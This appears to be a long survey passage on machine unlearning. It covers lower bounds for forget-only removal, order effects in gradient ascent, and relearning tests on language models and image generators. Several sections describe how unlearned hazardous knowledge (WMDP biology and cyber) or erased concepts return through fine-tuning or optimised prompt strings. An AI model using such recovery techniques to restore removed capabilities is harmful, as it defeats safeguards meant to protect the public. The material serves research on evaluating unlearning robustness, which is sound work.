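A large language model may be trained on trillions of tokens, almost all of which belong to the retain set. The developer may be unable to afford another pass over that text, or may no longer have it. Many methods, called forget-only methods, therefore use only the trained model and the forget set.

For some learners, removal is impossible without the retained data. Suppose a learner stores only the largest number it has seen. It stores 5 for both {5, 4} and {5, 1}. If the developer deletes the 5, retraining gives 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. A forget-only method starts from the same stored number and the same forget set in both cases, so it must produce the same answer (or, if it uses randomness, the same distribution of answers). It therefore can't match retraining in both cases, however long it runs.

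Gradient methods face the same problem in the earlier three-weight model, where training on the retained input (1, 1, 0) and the forgotten input (0, 1, 1) gave the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3). Training would have given the same weights if the retained input had been (1, 2, 1) with a target of 4. Retraining on the retained example alone gives the weights (1, 1, 0) in the original case but leaves the weights unchanged in the second case.

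Gradient steps on the forget set can't reach (1, 1, 0), because they move the weights only along (0, 1, 1) and leave the first weight at 2/3. If ascent stops when the forgotten prediction has fallen from 2 to its retrained value of 1, the retained prediction has also fallen, from 2 to 1.5. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) calls such damage "collateral forgetting" and finds that it concentrates on examples close to the forget set in the model's representation.

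### Different datasets behind the same model

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) turns the largest-number example into a general lower bound. It requires the unlearned and retrained models to have a Rényi divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ for every dataset and every permitted forget set. Before the comparison, the same unlearning method is run on the retrained model with an empty forget set, which allows the method to add noise. Running the method with an empty forget set must also leave a model close to the original. Without this condition, a method that always returned the same random model would meet the divergence requirement.

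Suppose $N$ datasets contain the same forget set and produce the same trained model, but their retrained models are at least $\Delta$ apart. A forget-only method has a single output distribution for all of them. To resemble retraining in every case, it needs a high probability of landing near each of the $N$ targets, but these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For a learner without randomness, this gives

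$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\log N + \frac1\gamma\log(1-u),\;\; \frac1\gamma\log\frac{N-1}{N} - \log u\right\},\qquad \gamma=\frac{q-1}{q},$$

where $q$ is the order of the divergence and $u$ bounds the chance that an empty request moves a model by more than some distance below $\Delta/2$. In the largest-number example, the targets 4 and 1 are 3 apart. If an empty request moves a stored number by more than 1 at most 1% of the time, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 3.2 at order 2. At 0.01% it must be at least 7.8. More noise permits a smaller $\varepsilon$, but it also spoils models from which nobody has deleted anything.

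Several standard learners have this problem. The datasets {−10, −10, 0, 0, 0} and {0, 0, 0, 10, 10} both have a median of 0, but deleting two zeros from each changes the median to −10 for the first and 10 for the second. Classifiers that place a threshold midway between the two classes can behave similarly.

The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) returns the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Let the forgotten input be (0.1, 0) with label +1. The retained data are either (0.1, 0.1) with label +1 and its negative with label −1, or the same pair built from (0.1, −0.1). Training on all the data gives (10, 0) in both cases, but retraining on only the retained data gives (5, 5) in the first and (5, −5) in the second. Scaling the inputs down increases the distance between the two retrained vectors without limit, so a method that lacks the retained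 data and adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise can't guarantee any finite $\varepsilon$, even for one deletion. The two vectors are also 90 degrees apart at every scale. Melamed and colleagues' single ascent step solves the same kind of problem when the inputs are nearly orthogonal, but the forgotten and retained inputs in this example are only 45 degrees apart.

The broadest result covers any learner that minimises the number of training errors, provided that a limited number of labelled examples can single out any classifier it can return. The proof uses so many copies of the forgotten examples that they outweigh the retained ones in the error count. The forget set is therefore always larger than the retain set, which is far from an ordinary deletion request. The SVM result avoids this weakness because it needs only one deletion from a dataset of any size above two.

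### What the model would have to store

A learner that stored its whole dataset could always retrain, so forget-only removal fails only because training discards information that removal needs. In the opening example, storing the two largest numbers would be enough to handle one deletion, and storing the $m+1$ largest would be enough for $m$ deletions.

Radić and colleagues measure this requirement by the mutual information $I(M;S)$, the amount of information the model $M$ contains about the dataset $S$. For possible forget sets $U_1,\dots,U_K$ with retrained models $W_1,\dots,W_K$, they prove that

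$$I(M;S) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{K} H(W_i \mid W_1,\dots,W_{i-1},\,U_1,\dots,U_i) - \text{penalty}.$$

Each term counts only the information a retrained model adds beyond the earlier ones, and the penalty grows as the unlearning guarantee gets weaker. For example, suppose a classifier stores the leftmost positive point. With 1,000 training examples spread over a million positions, that point gives about 10 bits of information about the dataset, but exact forget-only removal of up to 100 examples needs about 1,000 bits.

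Ridge regression (linear regression with a squared penalty) is a stronger test because its loss is strongly convex, so further training succeeds whenever the retain set is available. Suppose the model fits one coefficient to a category that has equally many examples labelled +1 and −1. The coefficient is 0 whether there are two examples or six. If the developer deletes one example labelled +1 and the penalty strength is 1, the retrained coefficient is −1/2 with two original examples and −1/6 with six. The correct result therefore depends on the number of examples, which can't be recovered from the trained coefficient. Radić and colleagues build datasets of this kind with 8,000 examples, where exact single deletions need about 1,600 bits of information and the trained coefficients contain none of it.

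The same gap appears in a problem with many solutions. Suppose ten unknown numbers must sum to 10, and another measurement fixes one of them at 1. The smallest solution is ten ones. If the developer deletes the sum, the smallest solution keeps the measured 1 and sets the other numbers to zero, but the developer can't tell from the ten ones which number was measured.

Storing one count per category would be enough in the ridge example. For linear regression in general, storing the Hessian of the loss would be enough, by the earlier formula for the difference between the original and retrained models. But the number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of parameters, or about $5\times10^{19}$ for a model with 7 billion parameters. For a deep network, the Hessian would also give only an approximation, since the curvature changes with the parameters.

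These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show that a typical request to remove data from a trained network must fail. Large networks memorise much more than they need for their task, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a method could use the extra information for certified removal. They attribute existing successes to easy requests, locally stable models, substitutes for the retained data, or definitions of unlearning that are weaker than matching a retrained model.

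### Dependence on the order of training

In those examples, one trained model has several possible retrained counterparts. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which several trained models share one retrained counterpart. Language models are trained in stages, such as instruction following and then safety, and training on the same datasets in a different order gives a different model. Yu and colleagues call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set.

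Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each training stage minimises the squared error on its own dataset plus a penalty on the distance from the previous stage's weights. One model trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A. Both then run gradient ascent on the same $k$ forgotten examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$. When one update is subtracted from the other, the targets cancel, and the difference between the two models after $t$ steps is

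$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^{t}\Delta_0 .$$

This argument reverses the contraction argument for strongly convex losses, in which each step shrinks the difference between two models. Here, each step enlarges the part of that difference that lies along the forgotten inputs. If the data come from continuous distributions, that part is nonzero with probability one, so the two models' predictions move apart exponentially. For any tolerance chosen in advance, at least one of the models is farther than that from the retrained model after enough steps.

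A model with one weight shows what this means for a developer. The weight starts at 0, and each training stage moves it halfway towards that stage's target, which is 1 for the retain set and −1 for the forget set. Training on the retain set alone gives 0.5. The table shows how the weight changes during gradient ascent on the forget set with a learning rate of 0.05.

| Position of the forget set | After training | After 2 ascent steps | After 7 ascent steps |
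|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.44 |
| Last | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0.46 |

Both models pass close to 0.5, but at different times, and after 50 steps they are about 59 apart. The theorem leaves open that a well-timed run could work for either model, but it shows that no large number of steps works for both. In this example no small number works for both either, so a developer would need to know the order of training to know when to stop.

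Yu and colleagues summarise the conflict as an "impossibility triangle", in which a method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: working without the training history, matching retraining, and using only forget-set gradients. This claim is broader than their proof, which covers gradient ascent on squared error. Another local rule might not enlarge the difference between models. Radić and colleagues' bound applies to every forget-only procedure, but only for learners that produce the same or nearly the same model from different datasets.

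The order of deletions can also matter. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) keeps the trained model fixed and varies the order in which the developer processes a batch of pending requests.

### Tests on language models

Yu and colleagues tested whether training order matters within the short runs that developers use. They fine-tuned five base models on four datasets:

- 4,000 instructions with responses, for ten epochs
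- 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, for four epochs
- 8,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K with worked solutions, for two epochs
- 4,500 unsafe requests with refusals, for two epochs

The refusals were the forget set. This dataset came first, second, third or fourth in training, while the other three kept their order, so the four versions of each model share one counterpart retrained without the refusals.

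Each version then went through one epoch of unlearning with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SimNPO, each applied separately. NPO slows ascent by multiplying each step by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was in the original model. With NPO's strength parameter at 0.5, the factor is 0.18 once the response is 100 times less likely. SimNPO removes the comparison with the original model. Neither NPO nor SimNPO includes an estimate of the probability a retrained model would give the response.

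The table shows the drop in the average log probability of the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings. Higher numbers mean more forgetting. During unlearning, the two largest models had half the learning rate of the others.

| Model and method | Forget set first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ascent | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, NPO | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
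| Llama 3.2 1B, SimNPO | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ascent | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 2.18 | 2.21 | 3.45 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimNPO | 1.79 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 13B, ascent | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B, NPO | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B, SimNPO | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ascent | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
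| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, NPO | 1.76 | 4.00 | 3.07 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SimNPO | 0.74 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, ascent | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, NPO | 0.12 | 1.02 | 2.31 | −0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, SimNPO | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.97 | 0.99 |

Forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the forget set last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. It appears in 13 of the 15 rows. The exceptions are the two Qwen models with SimNPO, though they mention only the smaller one. For the smallest Llama model under gradient ascent, the typical probability of a refusal fell by a factor of about 2,700 when the refusals were learned first and 1.2 when they were learned last (assuming natural logarithms). In the larger Qwen model, gradient ascent and NPO made the refusals more likely on average when they were learned last.

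Judging by the one-weight model, part of the reason is that a model fits its latest data most closely, so gradient ascent on that data starts with a smaller gradient. Yu and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because some pairs of Llama models began with nearly identical predictions and still diverged.

Speed alone doesn't explain the differences either. In the smallest Llama model, ascent removed less of the forget set when it came third than when it came first, but damaged the answers about fictitious authors more. The effect on GSM8K accuracy also varied with the order, by 24 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 28 for Qwen 2.5 14B under gradient ascent.

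Most of these figures come from single runs. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Qwen model with four random seeds, and the results for each training order were consistent over the first few steps and then spread out. The recency effect held in that model at every learning rate they tried and with a second learning-rate schedule, but in a Llama model it held only at larger learning rates. The experiment shows that the versions can't all match the retrained counterpart as they move apart, but it doesn't show which comes closest, because Yu and colleagues didn't train that counterpart.

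A smaller experiment tested whether forgetting one phrasing also removes its paraphrases. Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B and 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They trained the model on the three kinds of response in each of the six possible orders, then ran ascent on one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became unlikely. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first, both wordings became less likely than the refusal.

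Many unlearning benchmarks fine-tune a model on the forget set and then start unlearning immediately. If the recency effect is general, these benchmarks test forgetting at the point in the training order where it is slowest, and their results may not carry over to data seen early in training.

### What extra information changes

All these limits apply to methods that don't use the retain set, and Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use it. Gradient descent on the retain set can bring models with different training histories together, but not once they fit that data.

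A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, can help with non-convex losses too. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, return to a checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end of training, run $K$ steps on the retain set and add Gaussian noise. They certify the result for any loss with smooth, bounded gradients if the original training used full-batch gradient descent. For $T$ training steps, $n$ examples and $m$ deletions, the noise is proportional to

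$$\left[\left(1+\frac{\eta L n}{n-m}\right)^{T-K}-1\right](1+\eta L)^{K},$$

where $L$ is the largest curvature. It falls to zero when $K=T$, which is full retraining, but it can fall slowly. With $\eta = 0.01$, $L=1$, 1,000 training steps and a tiny forget set, repeating the last 500 steps reduces the noise by only 0.7% compared with not rewinding, and repeating the last 900 reduces it by 37%. The proof has to allow for a small early difference growing at every later step.

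Checkpoints can also help when the developer has only the forget set. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set and fine-tune it on that set. They then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the final model. In one test, OLMo 2 7B had been trained on misinformation about real people and other entities. Its accuracy on questions about those people and entities was 37.6%, compared with 49.8% for a model that had never seen the misinformation. Subtraction raised accuracy to 47.8% with the latest such checkpoint and 45.7% with one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier. The best competing method reached about 40%.

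The match with retraining was weaker on TOFU. The best version's answers were closest to the retrained model's on only 45% of questions about the forgotten authors, compared with 30% for NPO. In the three-weight model, subtraction from a checkpoint at zero has the same limitation as ascent, because it moves the weights only along (0, 1, 1).

It also matters when in training the checkpoint was saved. Rezaei and colleagues trained a small Llama model on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. On a score where the retrained model gets 1, the method scored 0.42 and 0.70 with checkpoints from before TOFU, and about one billionth with one from after it. The method therefore needs some of the history that Yu and colleagues assume is missing, and Rezaei and colleagues suggest that developers record when each piece of information is used in training.

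A developer who keeps a full training history has more options. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) stores the model after each step and a list of the examples used in that step, which allows retraining from the step that used the deleted example. Memory use grows with the number of steps times the number of parameters or the batch size, whichever is larger. *Form and Function* (2026) examines whether the optimiser's stored state can be corrected too. In simulations with a quadratic loss, local edits didn't reliably restore the state the optimiser would have had without the deleted data, but replaying the history reduced the error.

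The people who contributed the data could also hold some of the information. In *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023), the learner issues a ticket for every training example, and a deletion request must include the tickets for the examples to be removed. In the opening example, the ticket for 5 could contain the next largest number, which cannot be recovered from the stored 5. Total storage must still grow with the number of examples for any non-trivial class of models.

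Developers who can't obtain extra information need a target other than equivalence with retraining. Yu and colleagues see little prospect of using the retain set at scale, because the amount of retained data needed grows with the complexity of the data. They propose judging unlearning by several practical measures of its effects instead. Radić and colleagues suggest that task-level definitions of forgetting might require much less memorisation, but they don't prove it.

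## What the results mean for knowledge and behaviour in language models

Most of the results so far compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. When the target is a fact or a behaviour in a language model, retraining is usually too expensive, and there may be no clear forget set. A fact about a virus can appear in thousands of documents in different words, and a model may infer it from other facts. A habit such as flattering the user does not come from a particular list of training examples.

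Researchers therefore work with samples. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) define the forget set as a curated collection that demonstrates an unwanted capability and need not come from the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this task. One common collection is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Low accuracy on these questions shows only that the model doesn't give the answers now, so researchers usually train it a little further to test whether the knowledge returns.

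### Why training on retained data can bring forgotten data back

The clearest evidence on relearning is still Siddiqui and colleagues' aeroplane experiment, in which further training on the retain set alone raised forget-set accuracy from about 50% to nearly 100%. That training lasted 300 epochs, as long as the original training, but in their other tests 10 epochs were enough for near-complete recovery.

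The long-run contraction argument supports this kind of training, but here it moved the model's answers back towards the original model's. The match with the retrained model at 50% depended on when the researchers stopped training.

The earlier three-weight model, with retained input (1, 1, 0) and forgotten input (0, 1, 1), shows one way this can happen. Ascent lowered the forgotten prediction from 2 to its retrained value of 1, but it also lowered the retained prediction from 2 to 1.5, leaving the weights at (2/3, 5/6, 1/6). Descent on the retained example then returns the retained prediction to 2 and moves the weights to (11/12, 13/12, 1/6). This raises the forgotten prediction to 1.25, reversing a quarter of the drop without any further training on the forgotten example. The retrained weights, (1, 1, 0), already fit the retained example, so the same training leaves their forgotten prediction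 at 1.

In a linear model with one retained and one forgotten input of equal length, the share that returns is the square of the cosine between them. It is zero for orthogonal inputs and 81% at a cosine of 0.9. The overlap that slows descent-ascent in Chang and Khanna's theory therefore also helps to undo its effect. But overlap can't fully explain why the atypical aeroplane pictures returned almost completely, since they presumably have less in common with the retained pictures than typical ones do.

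#### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights by measuring the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned models, and the accuracy of models along that line. Methods that moved the weights only a short distance were the most prone to relearning. For SCRUB, one of these methods, accuracy stayed high along the whole line. But a region of low accuracy separated the retrained model from the original, even though both had started from the same random weights.

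Distance was the better predictor of the two. Three new methods tested the idea by pushing the model away from the original:

- Weight Distortion adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg fits the retain set while maximising the distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning fits the retain set while raising the loss at the midpoint between the two models.

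The first two resisted relearning much better than existing methods. The third created a larger barrier than other methods, but it moved the weights less and was less resistant. A method designed to withstand tampering in language models added no protection here.

These results fit the earlier theory of weight decay and noise. Fine-tuning on the retain set without a regulariser did not unlearn the pictures at all, as the vanishing-gradient argument predicts. Weight decay added some resistance to relearning, and noise at the start added more. However, the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. Moving the weights a long way can't be sufficient for unlearning, since a weight that no input uses could move any distance without removing anything.

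### Relearning in language models

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a test that doesn't need a retrained model. The tester applies unlearning to a set of independent facts, trains the model on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the information is gone, training on some facts shouldn't improve accuracy on the others.

For three datasets of facts that models had learned in pretraining, no method came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after this training. The fourth dataset consisted of random names and birthdays taught by fine-tuning, and the held-out birthdays did not return. An early version of this dataset gave some names two birthdays, and the result changed once Deeb and Roger corrected it. Unlike the other facts, the birthdays were both random and learned late, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Still, the result is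 a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach invented facts by fine-tuning. It doesn't contradict the recency effect, which concerns how fast a model stops giving an answer rather than whether the answer comes back.

#### The directions that recover first

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this test to study where in a model the knowledge returns. They recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and found their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were smaller but more resistant to relearning.

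A linear approximation of training gives a formula for the recovered share along component $k$:

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% along the second.

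As $T$ grows, the recovered share approaches 1 along every component with nonzero variance, so the formula alone implies that unlearning along minor components would eventually be undone too, only more slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the relearning gradients along minor components average out across examples, which would prevent recovery even in the limit. Their experiments use a limited amount of relearning, so they can't show whether recovery would eventually occur.

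Their method removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts mostly on the minor ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out WMDP questions. The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology, and chance accuracy is 25. RMU pushes activations towards a random direction. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of selected layers unlike the original ones, and here it also filters dominant directions out of the gradients.

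| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking, filtered | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| The same, on minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

With NPO, almost all the knowledge returned during relearning. Targeting minor components kept accuracy after relearning close to guessing, with little loss on a general-knowledge test (64.7 in the cybersecurity experiment and 64.5 in the biology one, against 65.1 for the original model). Xiao and colleagues emphasise the rise in accuracy during relearning, which this targeting reduced from 17.0 to 5.7 points on cybersecurity. Half of that reduction comes from a higher starting point, because the version without the targeting began below chance. Accuracy after relearning is the better guide,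 and it was 5.6 points lower with the targeting.

### Whether the test teaches the answers

A rise in accuracy after further training is evidence of failed unlearning only if the training didn't supply the knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that it sometimes does. They turned the TOFU facts into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and used Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on the others, even though those were about different invented authors. The model had no old knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have picked up regularities that the questions share.

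Feng and colleagues also question tests in which an optimised string of text before each question brings the answers back. In one such test, a 100-token string brought accuracy on fewer than 1,300 WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. They estimate that storing that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits and that the string can hold about 1,500. The answers would therefore fit in the string, but this doesn't show that it contains them. In a control experiment, they optimised a string on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that they had overfitted to the questions. When they used that string with the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as new information entering through the prompt, but the string may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

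Measured accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. In tests with an optimised string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. After relearning, models tended to regain their accuracy when the tester compared the probabilities of the four letters, but much less when the tester compared those of the answer texts, particularly after NPO. A test in a single format can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much knowledge remains.

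The objection applies most strongly to tests without a control. Siddiqui and colleagues used a retrained model as a control, and it gained almost nothing from the same training. The WMDP figures in the table above have no control, so part of each rise could come from practice with the question format. Such practice seems unlikely to explain most of the rise, since methods tested with the same relearning ended more than 25 points apart. In an earlier result that Feng and colleagues cite, relearning on only five retained samples raised an unlearned model's score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five samples can't contain hundreds of answers, but they could teach the model to respond in the expected form again.

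### When the outputs match a perfect target

Lee and colleagues avoided the missing-targets problem by supplying the correct outputs. They trained small models on data they fully controlled, then tested whether matching those outputs was enough.

In one setting, a language model with 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the goal was to remove its ability in Korean. The reference model was an identical network trained only on the English. In the other setting, the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each original model to reproduce its reference model's outputs on both the retain and forget data, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a network with random initial weights to reproduce the same outputs. Training a student model on a teacher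 model's outputs is called distillation.

All the models then trained on the forget data for 500 steps. The fine-tuned original relearned the capability quickly, while the fresh student relearned it about as slowly as the reference model.

Models with two weights in series can have this difference even when their outputs are identical. Let the prediction be $uvx$, with $u = v = 1$ after the original training. Setting $v$ to 0 makes the prediction 0 for every input. A fresh model with $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0$ also predicts 0. If both train on an input of 1 with a target of 1, at a learning rate of 0.1, the first model's prediction passes 0.5 after 6 steps and the second's after 31. The first model recovers faster because it kept a large $u$, so a smaller change in $v$ is enough to restore the answer.

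More output matching wouldn't help the first model. Its outputs already match, so the matching loss has a gradient of zero, and the weights stay where they are however long the training runs. The vanishing-gradient problem therefore arises even with a perfect target. For the same reason, Georgiev and colleagues' Datamodel Matching and similar methods, which fine-tune the original model towards estimated outputs, might not stop the knowledge from returning even if the estimates were exact.

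#### Distillation after unlearning

A developer has no reference model to distil from, but can distil from an unlearned model. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the capability with one of three ordinary methods, then trained a fresh network on the suppressed model's outputs. For all three methods, the student relearned the capability more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's resistance to relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept 62% accuracy on the operations to be retained and 6.8% on those to be removed, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method, and its student was less resistant.

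Training a fresh student costs nearly as much as retraining. A cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student starts from

$$w_{\text{student}} = (1-s)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + s\,\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random starting weights, $\beta$ scales them, and $s$ sets the amount of damage. At $s = 0$ nothing changes, and at $s = \beta = 1$ the student is a new network. More damage made the model more resistant but took more steps to repair. In the language setting, resistance rose roughly in line with computation, and even $s = 0.2$ helped noticeably. In arithmetic, clear gains needed an $s$ of at least 0.55.

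Shrinking the weights could also work without added noise, which is consistent with the earlier argument about strong weight decay. The repair is also optimisation, but it works because it starts from different weights.

UNDO did less well on a realistic model. With Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, it slowed relearning in every configuration, but accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining corpus. No experiment at that scale has shown that a longer repair would recover the lost accuracy.

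### Leaving the data out before training

The reference models in these experiments show what perfect filtering would achieve. They perform poorly on the unwanted capability and learn it slowly when trained on it. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched their resistance to learning the capability, using 60–80% of the computation needed to train on filtered data. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires the developer to judge all of it.

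That comparison is for a developer who already has an unfiltered model. A developer who decides before training has a different comparison to make. In the language setting, the filtered model was trained on 1 billion tokens and the original on 2 billion. If computation is proportional to tokens, training on everything and then removing Korean with UNDO would take 2.6 to 2.8 times as much computation as filtering first, not counting the labelling. The original model accounts for 2 of that and UNDO for the other 0.6 to 0.8. The advantage of filtering would be smaller in practice, where the unwanted data is rarely half of the total.

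Perfect filtering was possible because English and Korean, or addition and multiplication, are easy to separate. A filter for dangerous biology would miss some documents and discard some harmless ones, and a capable model might infer part of the missing material from what remains. Someone with access to the weights could also still teach the filtered model the material, though without the head start that unfiltered training would have given them.

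### How fast knowledge returns, and how models are connected

If the important difference between two models is how fast they relearn, that speed can itself be a measure of unlearning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, train the unlearned model on the forget set and add up how far its loss still is from the minimum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left(\ell_t - \ell_{\min}\right),$$

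where $\ell_t$ is the forget-set loss after $t$ steps. If the gap starts at 1 and halves at every step, the total approaches 2. If it shrinks by only 10% a step, the total approaches 10. For a convex loss, Tran and Woo prove that with gradient descent the total can't exceed the starting gap multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature.

They treat a higher score as better, which brings back the problem with escape. A model that descent-ascent has driven far past the retrained one starts with a huge loss and scores well. In their tests on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, SalUn had a high delay score but classified only 56.9% of the retained pictures correctly after forgetting a random 30% of the data, compared with 93.0% for retraining. The measure is more useful when the target is the retrained model's score instead of the highest possible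 one.

The researchers' own method shrinks the weights a little at every step, adds noise and trains on the retain set, with optional ascent on the forget set. In the same test, the noisy version without ascent classified 50.8% of the forgotten pictures correctly, compared with 47.0% for retraining and 60.9% for plain fine-tuning. Adding ascent didn't bring the model closer to the retrained one. The noisy version also relearned slowly, which supports the view that shrinking the weights and adding noise can produce much of the forgetting in classifiers.

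Noise and ascent had mixed effects in an image generator. Adding noise to an existing method, ESD, cut the score for generated nudity from 0.413 to 0.224. But the delay score also fell, from 538 to 524, and to 517 when ascent was added too, so the model with less unwanted output relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo attribute the faster relearning to the Adam optimiser, which they had to use instead of plain gradient descent. Their theory doesn't cover Adam, although most language models are trained with it or a close variant.

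*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) studies the paths between models. Two models are connected if some path through parameter space joins them without passing through much worse models. Cheng and Amiri looked at straight lines between unlearned and retrained language models on TOFU, and found that forgetting usually did not change smoothly along them, except with NPO. They conclude that most methods reach an acceptable result by a different mechanism from retraining. This would be more convincing with a comparison to the line between two retrained models, since two retrained models can also lie in separate regions.

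Along the line from the original model to an unlearned one, the model stopped repeating the forgotten text word for word before it stopped answering questions about its content correctly. In another test, performance on the forget and retain sets barely changed along a path between two unlearned models, but a privacy-leakage score whose ideal value is zero swung between about −100 and +100. Neither a steady loss nor good accuracy therefore guarantees that someone's data are safe.

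Cheng and Amiri also averaged the weights of five models along such a path. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the averaged model kept its unlearning better than a standard NPO model did, which they attribute to a flatter loss around the average. Before that training, averaging had lowered WMDP accuracy from 24.1% to 21.5%. They count this as an improvement, but both figures are below what random guessing would score.

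### Removed concepts in image generators

Developers of image generators often remove a concept and later fine-tune the model for another purpose. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the concept stays removed. They applied seven removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on related but different material. After removing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. For four of the methods, the table gives the percentage of generated images in which a classifier detected the removed concept.

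| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

EraseDiff looked nearly perfect at removing celebrities and objects before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning is unlikely to have retaught the model the celebrities' faces, because a model can't learn one person's face from pictures of other people.

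UCE's erasure held up best. UCE calculates its weight changes from a formula, ESD and EraseDiff use gradient training, and MACE combines the two. Direct calculation may therefore produce more durable changes than a short optimisation run, but a comparison of seven methods that differ in many other ways can't establish this. UCE also left most of the unsafe content in place from the start, so its stability on that content is weak evidence of durable erasure.

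Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, a forgotten concept always at least partly returns when the gradients of later training overlap with the concept's directions. Even a small overlap can matter, because a small gradient can cause a large change in a direction with little curvature. The three-weight model behaves the same way because its retained and forgotten inputs share a feature.

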